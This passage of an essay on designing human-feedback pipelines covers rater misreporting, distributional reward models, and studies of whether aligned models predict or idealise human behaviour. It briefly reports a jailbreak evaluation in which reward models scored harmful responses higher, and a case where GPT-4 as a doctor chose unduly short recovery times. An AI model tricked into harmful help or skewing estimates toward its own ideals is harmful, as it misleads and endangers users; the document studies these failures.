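The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. Raters who want the accurate letter to come first could choose the glowing letter over the discreet one, even though they think the glowing one is worse, to lower the discreet letter's count. If such choices reduced the discreet letter's support against the glowing one from 70% to 45%, the accurate letter would move into first place. The raters mentioned earlier who override their own judgment to influence a system could have this strategic motive, although the theorem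 does not show how many raters would think of it.

### Learning a range of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version, the reward model estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the probability that a rater chooses a over b is

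Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that does well by one standard and badly by another should get a large σ. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

To summarize how much hidden context affects a dataset, the researchers calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses themselves. They tested the method on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. With the first version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels when analyzed separately, but fell to 0.53 when the researchers combined them without recording which was which. With the second version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

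The method therefore detected the mixture without information about which question each rater had answered. But an r² of 0.53 came from mixed labels in one version and from unmixed labels in the other. A developer with only a mixed dataset would not know what r² to expect from unmixed labels, so a single value would be hard to interpret.

The researchers also tested whether the ranges could make a system safer. They collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. A standard reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. When the researchers used the second version and judged each response by the very bottom of its range, that share fell to 13.4%. Accuracy in identifying the more helpful response to ordinary prompts fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. The ranges alone did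 not help, because when the researchers used average scores instead, the new models scored the harmful response higher in 30.5% and 32.1% of pairs, more often than the standard model did.

The mixture in this experiment was partly artificial. In the original dataset, the prompts mostly revealed which standard the raters had applied, so a reward model could infer it. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. When asked to apply the original standard instead, GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels 63% of the time. The results show that the method can detect a strong conflict between two standards, but they don't measure how strong such conflicts usually are.

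A more basic limit is that the method cannot tell whether raters disagreed because some answered "should" and others "usually". A wide range shows that they disagreed for a reason missing from the data, but that reason could instead be their taste or their views on honesty. The method also cannot learn the ranges from one pair of letters. If 60% of raters choose the accurate letter, a lead of 0.36 with both standard deviations at 1 fits exactly as well as a lead of 1.07 with both at 3. Only a pattern across many comparisons can separate the two, and Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the method recovers the true distribution.

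Judging letters by the bottom of their range is also a value judgment, because it favors letters that score tolerably on both readings. In this example, that is probably the discreet letter. Such caution makes sense for jailbreaks, where one of the two standards concerns serious harm, but it is harder to defend for references, where it would penalize an honest letter for being unusual.

### Do trained models predict what people do?

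Existing models offer some evidence about which kind of norm this training favors. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* tests which model in each of 120 pairs, drawn from 23 model families, better predicts 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. Each pair consists of a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and an aligned model that the same organization trained further, typically on example answers and human preferences.

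The games included dividing a shrinking sum of money, deciding whether to trust a seller's advice, haggling over a price, and repeated matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. At each decision, the researchers gave the models the rules and the history of the game, and measured the probability each model gave to each possible choice. They counted a model as better if its probabilities correlated more closely with people's choices.

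| Setting | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, several rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation, several rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Matrix games, several rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games, one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Across the first four rows, base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. That total excludes pairs in which a model rarely gave a usable answer or neither model predicted people well. The advantage was often large. In bargaining, the typical gap in correlation was 0.22 for the smallest models and 0.36 for the largest, but in repeated matrix games it was only 0.04 to 0.11.

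The prompt format does not explain the result, because base models still won about five comparisons for each one they lost when both models in a pair received the same plain text. Telling the models to predict what a human would do did not help either. Base models then won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. So if an aligned model predicts conduct poorly, asking it explicitly about conduct may not be enough to correct it.

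The result reversed for games played once and choices between gambles (the last two rows of the table), and in the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, before the players had any history. This counts against the idea that alignment simply makes models worse at prediction. The researchers argue that raters approve of cooperative and fair behavior, so training on their choices makes such behavior more probable and bluffing and retaliation less probable. That distorts predictions mainly in longer games, where people have had time to develop trust or resentment.

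This is plausible, but "normative" has two meanings in the argument. It can mean behavior that raters approve of or the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In the one-round games, the aligned models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for the base models, and people's choices correlated with it at 0.62. But the equilibrium of a single Prisoner's Dilemma is to betray the other player, which most raters would not approve of. The one-round results may therefore show that aligned models have learned textbook game theory better, without showing that they have learned an injunctive norm.

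The study also can't show the effect of asking raters a different question, because the researchers did not vary it. The aligned models had gone through different combinations of example answers and preference training, any of which could have caused the shift. The study is further limited because the players in the longer games faced language models as opponents, and because all the models had openly available weights. To isolate the effect of the question, a developer would have to train copies of one base model on the same pairs of responses, with raters judging what should be done for one copy and what is usually done for the other.

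Even the "usually" copy might predict people badly, because reward training concentrates on the highest-scoring response, while an accurate prediction has to include less common responses as often as people give them. Suppose managers send glowing letters 70% of the time, and raters' choices match this exactly. If the model starts out writing both kinds of letter equally often and β is 0.2, training raises the share of glowing letters to about 99%.

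### Asking a model both questions

For the benchmark in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) wrote 697 scenarios about hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. In each, two people have identical qualifications but differ in characteristics such as race, gender or class. For example, two applicants compete for one interview as a field service technician. The researchers asked each of six models who is likely to be picked and, separately, who should be.

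Their main measure is the share of scenarios in which a model treats the two people equally under "should", minus the share under "likely". A model scores close to 1 if it predicts discrimination but does not recommend it, and close to 0 if it answers both questions the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.55, Claude Opus 4.6 0.52, and GPT-5.5 −0.14. In the technician example, Opus predicted that the white applicant would be picked but recommended the other applicant, whereas GPT-5.5 treated them equally under both questions.

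Part of GPT-5.5's negative score came from the instructions. In 255 scenarios, mostly about hiring and housing, the "should" prompt told the model to select one person and the "likely" prompt did not. Without that instruction, the average rose to 0.02. Forced choices also depended heavily on order, with all six models tending to favor whichever of the two identical candidates came first. A developer who tried only one order could have mistaken this for a preference between demographic groups.

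The measure shows whether a model's answers change with the question, not whether either answer is correct. A model that recommended equal treatment could score high even if it predicted discrimination against the wrong person. Predictions usually favored the historically advantaged person, in line with documented disparities, but in education three of the models tended to favor the disadvantaged person. Bhargava and colleagues also acknowledge that equal treatment is contested, since some people think a disadvantaged candidate should be preferred when qualifications are equal.

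In a simplified version of the prompts, removing single cue words such as "should" or "likely" moved a model's average score by up to 0.46 and changed the models' ranking, though it never changed whether a model's average was positive or negative. The researchers therefore advise comparing models only with a fixed set of prompts.

### When the question names neither

Users often give a model no such cue. Someone who asks for a reference letter doesn't say whether they want what a manager should write or what managers usually write. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) tested how GPT-4 answers when the question leaves this open. They asked it for the average, the ideal, and "the first number that comes to mind" for quantities such as daily hours of television. Many of the quantities were similar to those in Bear and Knobe's experiment.

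To locate the third answer between the other two, they calculated

(average − first number) / (average − ideal)

which is 0 if the first number equals the average and 1 if it equals the ideal. With the model set to give its most probable answer, the average for television was 3.5 hours, the ideal was 2 and the first number was 2.5, for a score of 0.67. The people in Bear and Knobe's experiment gave a "normal" amount that scores 0.58 on the same scale, although "normal" and "first number" are different questions.

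When the answers included some randomness, the first number fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 quantities (p = 0.033). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 gave a number close to 3 for most quantities, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. Most ideals were below the average, often at zero, so a small number usually counted as a shift toward the ideal. A model that answered 3.3 to every question would have been on the ideal side for 26 of the 36.

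An experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", avoids this problem. The researchers gave GPT-4 the weekly hours that 100 people spent on it, which averaged about 45, and attached a grade to each number. More hours earned better grades in one version and worse grades in another, and a control version had no grades. When asked for the average, GPT-4 gave answers that did not differ significantly from the true figures, whatever the grades were. When asked for a sample, it picked a number shifted toward the better grades, according to the project's page, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025). Evidently GPT-4 could report the average when asked for it, but blended it with the ideal when asked for a sample. Bear and Knobe found much the same in people who saw the made-up hunting tool.

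The final paper, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), extends the work to real-world subjects such as public health and economic trends. According to the project's page, the work covers 500 concepts and 15 models, and the answers consistently lean toward the ideal. In one case study, GPT-4 played a doctor estimating recovery times and tended to choose shorter times than its own average, which could lead to patients going home too early. The models' ideals also often conflicted with people's, so raters or patients may not approve of an answer that leans toward the model's ideal.

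The pull toward the ideal was stronger in larger models and in models that had gone through RLHF or instruction tuning. This fits the idea that training on raters' judgments moves a model from what is usual toward what someone considers good. But the researchers only coarsely separated the effects of the original training text from those of later training, and they list the source of the ideals as an open question. Many could come from the original text, since people often write about what they should do, such as how much television they ought to watch.

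## Which question a feedback pipeline should ask

Developers have limited control over the ideals a model picks up from its original training text, but they decide what to ask raters. The table applies four possible questions to the intern's letter.

| Question | What the answers estimate |
|---|---|
| Which letter do you prefer? | How many raters would choose each letter for themselves |
| Which letter should the assistant write? | How many raters think the assistant should write each letter |
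| Which letter would most people say it should write? | What raters believe about other people's views |
| Which letter do managers usually send? | What raters believe about managers' conduct |

The last two questions ask raters for their beliefs about things a developer could often measure directly, by polling people for their own views or by counting letters. A developer who asks either question needs a reason for wanting raters' beliefs.

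### Why a rater's answer counts

The right question depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles: extending the developer's judgment, giving evidence, and holding authority.

Raters who extend the developer's judgment apply it to cases the developer has no time to decide, and the developer can overrule them at will. Coyne classifies InstructGPT this way because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. None of the four questions suits this role, and "Which best fits company policy?" would be better. The answer is a rule-violation label when the policy explicitly covers the case. Otherwise, raters have to predict what the developer would say, so they report a normative expectation about the developer instead of the public.

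Raters who give evidence tell the developer something the developer doesn't already know. This can be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. These answers give the developer a reason to believe something, so it would be irrational to ignore them because they are unwelcome.

Raters with authority settle a question because of who they are, even if the developer thinks they chose badly. Coyne compares them to a small legislature and says they must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer must have agreed to let them decide. OpenAI's staff kept the final say over the Model Spec, so by that standard the participants in OpenAI's collective alignment study provided evidence but did not have authority.

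| Role | Question that fits | Who should answer | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | Which letter fits our policy? | People who judge as the developer would | An error or an unclear policy |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this statement in the letter true? | People who know the subject | An error |
| Evidence about a community | Any of the four questions, depending on what the developer wants to know | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A divided community |
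| Authority | Which letter should the assistant write? | A representative group whose decision the developer will accept | A dispute that needs a voting rule |

Coyne thinks that asking raters which output they prefer can also be a way of giving them authority. The "should" question seems better suited for that purpose, since someone could enjoy receiving a flattering letter without deciding that assistants may write them for everyone. Even with the right question, it is debatable how much authority paid raters can have, since they usually don't discuss the issues with one another and the people they represent can't vote them out.

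A pipeline can fail by mixing raters' roles. If a company recruits raters to represent the public and then removes those who disagree with its staff, it ends up with neither a good sample of public opinion nor a clear record of its own policy. Vague instructions have a similar effect. A rater told to "make sure the outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal judgment, so different raters may apply different standards. Coyne also warns that a company may attribute its own decisions to the public, which makes the company look less responsible for any harm than it is.

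Coyne's main recommendation is to split a judgment into parts and design a separate pipeline for each. Whether the intern's letter contains a false statement, for example, is a matter of evidence. Whether its tone should be warm or formal is mostly up to the developer, who has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Reasonable people disagree about whether an assistant should help a manager exaggerate, so either a representative group should decide or the developer should decide openly and take responsibility. Coyne acknowledges that combining the parts into one reward remains a problem, but points out that a single combined question also involves weighing them against each other, with the weights left unstated.

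### From preference to the role of an assistant

Preference is the easiest of the four things to ask about, and it is often the right one for matters that concern only the user. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that a learned reward can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving math homework. In these tasks, people know roughly how they would trade cost against quality, or time against comfort.

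The question works less well when the output affects someone other than the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The answers may accurately measure what users would enjoy, but they leave out the writers who hold the copyright. The intern's letter has the same problem, because the next employer has no say in which draft is chosen.

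A defender of preferences could reply that raters care about other people too, so the developer should ask what they prefer all things considered. Raters would then consider the interests of the writers and the employer. But a rater who weighs everyone's interests is close to judging what the assistant should do, and asking that directly would be clearer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences should not be the target of alignment. In their view, much of what developers call preference data already consists of judgments about whether a response meets a standard, such as harmlessness, and a model learns the standard from those judgments. They conclude that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its social role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant.

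They suggest what that ideal might include. A good assistant admits when it is uncertain what the user wants. It helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the user's deeper values, which can matter more than an immediate request, and it considers other people's interests. Such an assistant would still write the manager's reference for the intern, but it might point out that the intern is not one of the most gifted people the manager has ever worked with, and offer a warm but accurate letter.

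In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) also say the standard depends on the AI's role. What is appropriate for a comedy-writing assistant is not appropriate for a customer-service representative, and the same person will judge a chatbot in a game for adults differently from one in a game for children. A rater who sees only a prompt and two responses may have to guess the role, so the question should state it.

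Their theory also suggests why raters remain useful to a developer that has written down its standard. Some norms are implicit. People agree on whether someone is standing too close in a conversation, but could not state a precise rule for the right distance. A rater may likewise recognize that a reference is too effusive without being able to say how many superlatives are too many. Raters' judgments of examples can capture implicit standards that a written policy would miss.

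It is hard to say who should decide what a good assistant is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate the standards. If they can't agree, developers could use the standards those people would hypothetically agree to or, if a system has little effect on outsiders, let each group run its own system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on principles much more easily than on how to rank every possible outcome.

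That is plausible, but agreement on a principle can be shallow. People in PRISM, for example, gave different meanings to truthfulness. Two raters could both endorse "the assistant should be truthful" and still disagree about a letter that leaves out the intern's mistakes. Relying on hypothetical agreement also gives a good deal of power to whoever imagines what people would agree to. Asking raters what the assistant should do in specific cases helps check both problems, provided the developer records the disagreements.

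Leibo and colleagues worry less about such disagreements because they think societies work without shared values as long as they have accepted ways of settling conflicts. For an assistant, this could mean a default that users can change within limits, as many PRISM participants wanted.

### Norms for managers and norms for assistants

The "should" question also has to specify who is acting, because a rater might think that a manager may exaggerate a little for a likable intern but that an assistant should not. One reason is that a manager who inflates a letter misleads one employer, while an assistant that does so for every manager could make references worthless across a whole trade. Another is that someone can ask the manager to defend the letter. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) argues that we hold agents, not machines, accountable for what they do.

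There are also reasons to expect the norms to be similar. The letter goes out under the manager's name, and the employer will read it using the same conventions as for any other reference. If a norm exists to protect the reader from being misled, it shouldn't matter much who drafted the letter.

Leibo and colleagues define norms by conventional patterns of approval and disapproval, which people continue largely because of precedent. Managers have written references for generations, but there is far less precedent for assistants writing them. People may have personal opinions about what an assistant should write before any shared norm exists. If so, raters asked what most people would say about the assistant could end up guessing at a consensus that hasn't formed, or applying the norm for managers.

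A developer can test how far norms for people carry over to assistants by randomly assigning raters to answer either "What should the manager write?" or "What should the assistant write?" about the same drafts. Similar answers would support training assistants on that topic with datasets like Social Chemistry 101, whose rules are about how people should behave. Different answers would be harder to interpret, because a rater may hold the assistant to the same standard as the manager but trust it less, as people did with the self-driving car after seeing it crash.

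### When people misjudge one another

Asking raters what most people would say has some practical advantages. It discourages them from reporting personal quirks and lets the developer pay for accurate guesses. It might also let a small, unrepresentative pool of raters report on a larger population. Coyne allows for this, since some people may be unusually good at detecting community standards. These advantages all depend on raters knowing what others think.

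*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a 2017 study of 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. The men attended sessions of about 30 people from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

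In a national online survey of about 1,500 men, 82% agreed with the statement, and 92% of those who estimated that percentage guessed too low. To check whether men were hiding their real opinions, the researchers asked some of them only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that nobody could tell which ones. Support measured this way was 80%, so dishonesty is unlikely to explain the gap.

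The results from Riyadh are less extreme than the usual definition of pluralistic ignorance. The median guess was 67%, so most of the men knew that supporters were a majority. If the researchers had asked only whether most men in the room agreed, the majority answer would probably have been right. But three to five months later, they asked participants about a different group, having them estimate, without payment, how many of 30 randomly chosen neighbors would agree. Men who had not learned the true figures estimated 44% on average, which is less than a majority.

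Errors of this size would matter in training. Suppose a developer used these percentages as the share of raters who prefer a response supporting women's right to work over one opposing it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the men's own views would give the supportive response a reward lead of ln(0.87 / 0.13), or 1.90. Their guesses about the others in the room would reduce the lead to 0.53, and their guesses about their neighbors would turn it into a deficit of 0.24. The opposing response would then get the higher reward, although a large majority of the men disagreed with it.

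The misperception also affected what the men did. Bursztyn and colleagues showed half of them the true figures for their session. In that half, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service instead of taking a gift card, compared with 23% of the others. In the follow-up, 16% reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. The difference in wives' employment was small and not significant. A model trained on what people think others believe could reinforce the misperception by repeating it to users who already share it.

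It is hard to predict where such errors will occur. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicates the underestimation but finds markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. In a later survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, men who very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives underestimated support by 40 percentage points on average, compared with 4 points among those who discussed it very often. The lack of discussion may cause the error, or men who expect disapproval may avoid the subject. Either way, raters' guesses could be least reliable on sensitive subjects, where a developer may most want to know what the public thinks.

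A representative sample of people's own views is therefore better evidence of what an assistant should do than people's guesses about each other's views. The guesses are still worth collecting, because a gap between the two reveals pluralistic ignorance. An assistant that knew about the gap could tell a worried user that more people agree with them than they think.

### What usual practice is good for

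Training on usual practice may not be neutral, even if the developer only records what people do and takes no position on what they ought to do. The creators of Delphi, a system that gives moral verdicts, defended it on similar grounds, saying that it modeled the moral judgments people actually make and did not lay down moral truths. Talat and colleagues reply that giving a verdict on a new situation amounts to telling people how they ought to act, so a system that does this is normative whatever its training data are called.

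Talat and colleagues also argue that averaging judgments treats the common view as the correct one. In a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the truth. That average could be checked against a weight that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, but moral questions have no such measure. In parts of Europe most people hold anti-Roma views, and a model trained on their judgments could learn those views as moral standards. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy" because the majority gets its way without an open debate.

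Delphi was trained on judgments about conduct, not on descriptive norms, which record what people actually do. The criticism applies even more clearly to descriptive norms, because people often do things they themselves disapprove of. If raters report that managers usually send glowing letters and the developer turns those answers into rewards, the model will write more glowing letters. Nothing in its output will show that the raters were only reporting what managers do.

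The developer could avoid this by having the model attribute the information. Instead of "it's rude", the model could say "most of the American workers in this survey called it rude", which is a claim about a group of people that a user can check and reject. Talat and colleagues accept that a good model of such data might reproduce the spread of opinion in the population that supplied it, but they object to presenting that opinion as an answer to the moral question. Users may still treat an attributed majority view as advice, but the attribution gives them a reason to ask who was surveyed.

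Raters answering the "should" question can follow common practice where it settles what one should do, as it does for many conventions, such as how to address an employer or where to put the date. They can also ignore common practice where it is a poor guide, as with false praise. Raters answering the "usually" question have to report common practice in both cases.

Knowledge of usual practice has other uses, in which the model predicts or informs instead of choosing a standard:

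- **Simulating people.** A manager who wants to rehearse a salary negotiation needs an opponent who sometimes bluffs, as real people do, even if raters disapprove of bluffing.
- **Predicting reactions.** If most references exaggerate, an employer may read a measured one as a warning. An assistant that knows this can keep the letter accurate and add specific evidence of the intern's punctuality, so that it doesn't seem cold.
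- **Knowing conventions.** Users expect a reference to have roughly the usual length, opening and layout.

When the goal is to simulate people or follow conventions, real letters or recorded negotiations are better evidence than raters' beliefs about what people write or say. Beliefs matter more for predicting reactions, because an employer's reaction depends on what they think other managers write, whether or not they are right.

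### Paying raters to agree

As in the coordination game, a bonus for matching the majority gives raters in the minority a reason to hide their views. None of the studies described here measured this effect on people who rate AI responses, so the numbers below are hypothetical. Suppose 70% of raters think the assistant should write the accurate letter and 30% favor the glowing one. If everyone reports their own view, the accurate letter's lead in reward is 0.85. If two-thirds of the minority switch sides to earn the bonus, 90% choose the accurate letter, its lead rises to 2.20, and the reward model learns to treat the raters as closer to agreement than they are.

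Payment can also hide the majority's view. If most raters approve of something but think that most others don't, as many of the Saudi men may have thought about their neighbors, the bonus gives them a reason to report disapproval. If enough of them do, the data will wrongly show that most raters disapprove.

Screening can have the same effect without a bonus. Coyne reports that when OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, it tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This is reasonable if raters are meant to apply the developer's judgment on its behalf, but it is a problem if they are supposed to represent the public, because the prospect of losing the job may be a stronger reason to conform than a small bonus.

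When a developer averages raters' answers, the result can hide a minority view, even if the raters answered honestly. Görges and Nosenzo describe a study by Fromell and coauthors in rural Kenya, where villagers on average considered it appropriate to share most of one's wealth with others in the village. When the researchers grouped people with similar answers, they found that some held the opposite norm and approved of accumulating wealth. Supporters of sharing were older and poorer. An assistant trained on the average might tell a young villager who wanted to save that the village expects sharing, although the villager's peers may see nothing wrong with saving.

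The minority can also be the group with the most at stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters don't notice certain forms of discrimination, a model trained on their majority verdicts will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest recruiting the people most directly affected or, when disagreement is serious, giving full weight to whoever objects most strongly. The people affected may also know more about the harm. But deciding which groups get extra weight is a decision about what is right, and a rule that always follows the strongest objection would let one person block a harmless answer.

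A developer can keep a minority view in the data without making the model adopt it. *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, a set of informal notes, suggests rewarding models for pointing out that a view is controversial, without pressing users to abandon it. The developer can do this only if the minority's answers stay in the data, so raters should earn bonuses for guessing accurately about other people, never for agreeing with others when they give their own opinions.

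### A protocol for one item

The following procedure is a proposal, and all its results are invented. The item is the manager's request with the three drafts: glowing, accurate and discreet. Raters judge each draft separately, so they can accept or reject all three. The table shows how the developer would collect and store the answers.

| Stored as | Wording | Who answers | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
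| Own view | "In your own opinion, should an AI assistant write this letter for the manager?" (It should; it may if the manager asks; it should not) | 200 managers, 200 people who hire, 200 recent job applicants | Flat fee |
| Expected view | "How many of the 200 managers in this study said that the assistant should not write this letter?" | The same 600 people, after giving their own view | Flat fee, plus £1 for a guess within 10 of the true number |
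| Usual practice | "We collected 100 real references for interns in your trade. How many called the intern one of the best the manager had worked with?" | 200 other managers | Flat fee, plus £1 for a guess within 5 of the count |
| Preference | "If you were this manager, which letter would you most like to receive from the assistant?" | Another 200 managers | Flat fee |
| Factual label | "Does any statement in this letter contradict the manager's notes?" | Two trained checkers | Flat fee |

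The wording names the actor, the situation and the person whose view counts. It avoids "better", "normal" and "appropriate", which raters could read in several ways. The middle answer, "it may if the manager asks", lets raters distinguish what the assistant should do by default from what it may do on request.

The reference group includes people who write references, people who rely on them and people whose careers depend on them. A developer releasing the assistant in several countries would need a separate sample in each. Raters give their own view before they learn they will have to guess other people's, so the bonus can't influence that view. Their first answer may still influence the guess, so another 100 people should guess without giving their own view first.

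Before each question, raters identify whether it asks about their own opinion, most managers' opinion, what managers usually do, or company policy. Those who choose wrongly see an explanation and try again. The developer records everyone's first attempt and analyzes the results with and without the people who got it wrong, because dropping them all could change who the sample represents. After the last question, raters say again whose view they reported, which can reveal confusion that developed during the survey.

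Suppose 62% of managers, 85% of people who hire and 40% of job applicants say the assistant should not write the glowing letter. The average of the three groups is 62%, the same as among managers alone, and reporting only that figure would hide that most applicants would accept the letter. Suppose also that 124 of the 200 managers object but managers guess, on average, that only 70 do, and that 70 of the 100 real references are glowing. Many managers may then be sending letters they think an assistant should not write, partly because they believe most of their colleagues do not object.

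The developer should decide whether the result will be binding before collecting any answers. If it will, the developer also has to fix the rule for settling disagreements between the groups in advance, or it could choose whichever rule gives the answer it wanted. If the answers are only evidence, the developer can still allow the glowing letter, but should publish the figures and explain the decision.

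The developer stores each answer in its own field, because answers merged into one score could not be separated later. With each answer, the developer records the exact wording, the date, the rater's group, the order of the drafts and the result of the comprehension check. Only the "own view" answers train the part of the reward that represents what the assistant should do. The expected views show where people misjudge one another, and the answers about usual practice help test whether the model can predict what managers believe about references. The preferences can guide style choices among letters that most people find acceptable.

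This procedure takes more than 1,000 people per item, so it is practical only for a limited set of contested cases. For the rest, the developer can use ordinary comparisons with the "should" question stated explicitly, then test the finished reward model on the contested cases. If the model scores the glowing letter above the accurate one, but most people in all three groups ranked the accurate one higher, the developer knows which comparisons to examine first.
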